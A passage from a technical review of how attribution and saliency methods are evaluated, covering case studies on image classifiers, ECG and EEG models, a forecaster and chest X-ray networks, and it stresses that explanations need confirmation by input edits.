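Chung and colleagues ran a more recent preference study of explanations in time and frequency, covering 19 classes from seven datasets. For each class, participants saw a plot of the average series with the feature that each of four methods rated most important, and they ranked the methods. Averaging favours features that occur at the same time in every series, because a rhythm that starts at different times largely cancels out. They also left out two datasets because the important features of each class were too hard to distinguish. Leaving these out makes the ranking easier, but it removes the series for which people most need an explanation.

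## Case reports from medicine, audio and forecasting

A case report describes what researchers found when they applied an explanation method to one model. It can show that the explanation led them to a fact about the model, provided they confirmed that fact another way, such as by editing the input or retraining the model. It cannot show how often the method misleads, because researchers rarely publish explanations that led to no confirmed finding. If a method suggested ten shortcuts and nine were false, a report on the tenth would look as convincing as one on a method that is always right.

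### Horses, aeroplanes and a pinball game

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. The deep network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, but on some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted a photographer's source tag in the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

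The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the deep network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues weakens the map as evidence but does not change the conclusion about the classifier. They used LRP with the same settings that had marked the horse tag, and it gave a visible watermark extra importance even when the watermark had been uninformative in training. The marked tag was therefore only a reason to test the classifier, and the proof came from the edited pictures. Visibility may not fully explain why LRP marked the tag, since the tag was just as visible in the deep network's input, yet that network's maps favoured the horse. However, the two models have different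 structures, so LRP calculates their scores differently.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a computer to group the deep network's maps by similarity. One group of aeroplane pictures had high scores along the borders, in the padding added to make each picture square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, so contrast is unlikely to explain the scores. The researchers had missed the pattern when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used it.

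The same paper describes a network that learned to play the Atari game Pinball. Attribution maps highlighted the high-scoring switches but not the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the network nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a switch, without ever needing the flippers. Watching the games would have revealed this trick without any maps, so the maps were mainly useful for choosing which games to watch.

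### The average level of a heartbeat

Vielhaben and colleagues explained a convolutional network that sorts single heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the relevance scores over time highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would want. When they converted the scores to frequencies, much of the relevance fell on frequency zero, the average level of the recording. This component had the highest score in 44.3% of the test recordings and in an even larger share of normal beats. They concluded that the network had learned to rely on the average instead of the features that cardiologists use.

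They do not report changing the average and recording the new predictions. Without that test, the conclusion is doubtful. Suppose a network returns only the height of the QRS spike, which is 1 in a recording with an average of 0.2. The time map gives the spike the whole score of 1. The frequency map gives the average a score of 0.2, its contribution to the spike's height, and divides the other 0.8 among the remaining frequencies. A narrow spike contains many frequencies, so each gets a small share and the average can easily get the highest score, even though the network is using a feature that cardiologists consider.

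A useful test would change the recording's average without changing the beat, for example by altering the padding that brings each recording to a fixed length. The output of a network that uses only the spike would then stay the same. Adding a constant to the whole recording would not settle the question, because it would also raise the spike and change this network's output.

Vielhaben and colleagues also compared two networks that identify a speaker's sex, one trained on waveforms and one on the strength of each frequency. The two networks' frequency maps had an average correlation of only 0.43. Scores were highest at the pitch of the voice and its multiples for the waveform network, but mostly at the pitch alone for the frequency network. For female voices, frequencies between 18 and 20 Hz also had high scores in the frequency network, which the researchers interpret as noise.

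The main bands agree with published pitch ranges for men and women, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. Filtering out the lowest frequencies and classifying the recordings again would show whether the noise affects the result. The evidence is better for the spoken zeros with added noise, because the network's outputs for noisy recordings of other digits confirmed that it used the noise as a shortcut. But the researchers had created this shortcut themselves, so the case doesn't show that the map can help find an unknown one.

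### Heart rate, seizures and a forecast

Kechris and colleagues applied Cross-domain Integrated Gradients to three existing models. The first, KID-PPG, estimates heart rate from a light sensor worn on the wrist. A clean pulse has a strong component at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that frequency, and movement adds components at other frequencies. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the high attribution scores were at the two pulse frequencies. In another, where it was off by 26.78 beats per minute, they were at frequencies unrelated to the heart.

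The true heart rate can be used to check independently which frequencies belong to the pulse, but not whether the other frequencies caused the error. One could test this by removing them from that recording and seeing whether the estimate moves towards the true rate.

Kechris and colleagues instead ran removal tests on recordings from 15 people. Besides deleting the highest-scored frequencies, they tested keeping only the top 3%. The estimate then differed from the original by 38 beats per minute on average, compared with 95 when they kept the top 3% of time points and 124 when they kept random frequencies. When they kept the top half of the frequencies, the difference was 10 beats per minute. The scores therefore identify frequencies that matter to the network in general, although the comparison with time points is as uneven as it was for deletion.

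The seizure detector is a transformer that reads 19 channels of brain activity recorded from the scalp. Each channel mixes several sources, such as epileptic activity, muscle movements and electrical noise. Kechris and colleagues separated these sources with independent component analysis, which splits the recording into components that are as statistically independent as possible. In their main example, the component with the highest score contained most of the epileptic activity, visible as a pattern of spikes and waves at about 4.5 Hz. Components with muscle activity had scores near zero.

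They checked these scores by changing the input. The table shows how much the predicted probability of a seizure changed on average in recordings where the model had detected one.

| Test | Highest-scored component | Random component |
|---|---|---|
| Delete this component | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Keep only this component | 0.07 | 0.44 |

The model clearly uses the highest-scored component. The other components must also contain much of the evidence, because removing that component changed the probability by only 0.18. However, a random component is a weak control, since epileptic activity may be the strongest signal in the recording. The tests also don't identify a component's source, so someone has to recognise the waveform.

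For TimesFM, a large pretrained forecaster, Kechris and colleagues generated a series that combined exponential growth with a repeating seasonal pattern. They split the series into trend and season and attributed the forecast to each. One step ahead, the attributions were 7.5 for the trend and −1.96 for the season, both close to the true values. Further ahead, the forecast error grew from 0.2 to 2.14, and the attributions differed from the true trend by 21% and from the true season by 5.1%. They conclude that TimesFM gives the trend too little weight.

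The researchers generated the trend and season, so they know the true ones, but they report no removal test for this model. Their comparison also assumes that TimesFM uses the trend in the input only to forecast the trend, and the season only to forecast the season. One could check the main claim without attribution by averaging the forecast over a full seasonal cycle, which removes most of the season and shows whether the growth is too slow. One could then vary the growth rate while keeping the season fixed.

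Kechris and colleagues caution that their method alone cannot prove how a model behaves. The evidence is stronger for the horse tag and the aeroplane padding than for the heartbeat's average or the forecaster's weak trend, because in those two cases Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the feature the map had marked.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' markings

In medicine, researchers often compare attribution maps with experts' markings. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings, including enlarged hearts and lung lesions. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others outlined it independently to show how closely radiologists agree.

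Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but in a July 2022 version of the study its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group of radiologists'. Its hit rate, the share of maps whose highest point lay inside the outline, was 29.4% worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM matched the outlines better than the radiologists did on two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

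The comparison counted only X-rays in which the network had correctly detected the finding. Even so, Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether a poor match came from the network or the map. For example, the network recognised medical devices such as tubes very well, but the highest point of the map lay on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on something nearby, or the map may have been too coarse to mark a thin tube.

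Even with more recent networks, Grad-CAM still locates findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured Grad-CAM hit rates on 520 findings that radiologists had also located. The rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

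Some of the agreement that does exist arises because each finding tends to appear in a particular place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the high-scored region of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size in other positions, such as the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box scored perfectly on a lenient measure. Grad-CAM and the closely related class activation map reliably beat the best-placed control box on only two to four of the other seven findings. In another collection, radiologists' boxes passed the same kind of test on four to seven of seven or eight findings, so the test is difficult but not impossible to pass.

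### Why agreement with experts is not faithfulness

A faithful map may not match a radiologist's outline of the disease, because it marks what the network used. If a network recognises a disease from a hospital tag, a faithful map marks the tag and so doesn't match the outline. A method that always marked the lungs would match better, but it wouldn't show that the network relied on the tag.

Qiu's study includes an example of this difference. It introduces PACE, a method that multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which marks places where the X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. A separate network, trained without diagnoses, produces the second map. Although this map does not use the classifier, on its own it matched 54% of 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, about as many as the class activation map did. A box counted as matched if the area it shared with the map was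 at least a tenth of their combined area.

To measure faithfulness, Qiu covered one small square of the X-ray at a time, recorded the change in the classifier's score, and correlated these changes with each map. The table shows the results for one network.

| Map | Share of radiologists' boxes matched | Correlation with the effect of covering |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 0.53 | 0.22 |
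| Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| PACE | 0.64 | 0.15 |

PACE agreed best with the radiologists but correlated least with the classifier, and its correlation was also the lowest on two other networks and a second collection of X-rays. The test itself partly explains the low correlations, because covering one square at a time misses redundant evidence. PACE's closer match with the radiologists is less certain than its lower faithfulness, because two other rules for drawing the boxes reduced its share to 0.42 and 0.44, below both other maps.

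Training can also improve agreement without clearly improving faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify three types of brain tumour from MRI scans. They trained one version with an extra objective that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The highest point of the map fell inside the tumour 36% of the time with this objective, compared with 27% without it. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third removal test gave the same result for both versions.

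For pituitary tumours, both versions were more than 94% accurate, yet the map's highest point lay on the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps may still be correct. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one can predict the tumour type in this collection from other parts of the scan, partly because of how its creators selected the slices. If a network uses this information, its map should mark more than the tumour.

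Removal tests on medical images need the same caution as those on photographs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, reports that the results also depend on whether one measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays looked more focused than those of several other methods. But when the study kept only the highest-scored parts of each X-ray, Grad-CAM scored lower (0.594) than a random selection (0.683). This doesn't prove the maps were wrong, because scattered pixels may preserve the overall appearance of an X-ray better than a single region does.

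### Convincing maps of wrong diagnoses

Maps might still be useful in hospitals if doctors could take a strange-looking one as a sign of a mistake. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by training two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and applying them to X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms. For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, relative to the chest's share of the image.

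The table shows how well this concentration and the convolutional network's own confidence each separated the network's correct reports from its false alarms. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Hospital | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Concentration was informative only in Hanoi, and even there confidence was more informative. Chapagai and colleagues combined the two, using data from the training hospital to set their weights. In Hanoi, the combination did slightly worse than confidence alone. At a given level of confidence, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

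The measure is crude because the map usually lies within the chest whether a report of pneumonia is correct or false. Comparing each map with the typical location of the finding might detect more errors. The training hospital's labels came from written reports and contain mistakes, so some apparent false alarms there were probably correct.

These results don't show that the maps were unfaithful. The convolutional network averages its last feature maps over the image and then applies a linear layer, so its class activation map $M_c$ for finding $c$ satisfies

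$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

where $HW$ is the number of positions in the map, $z_c$ is the network's score for the finding and $b_c$ is a constant. The map therefore shows exactly how much each position in the last layer contributes to the score, and Grad-CAM is the same map with its negative values set to zero. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence in that layer, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct diagnosis.
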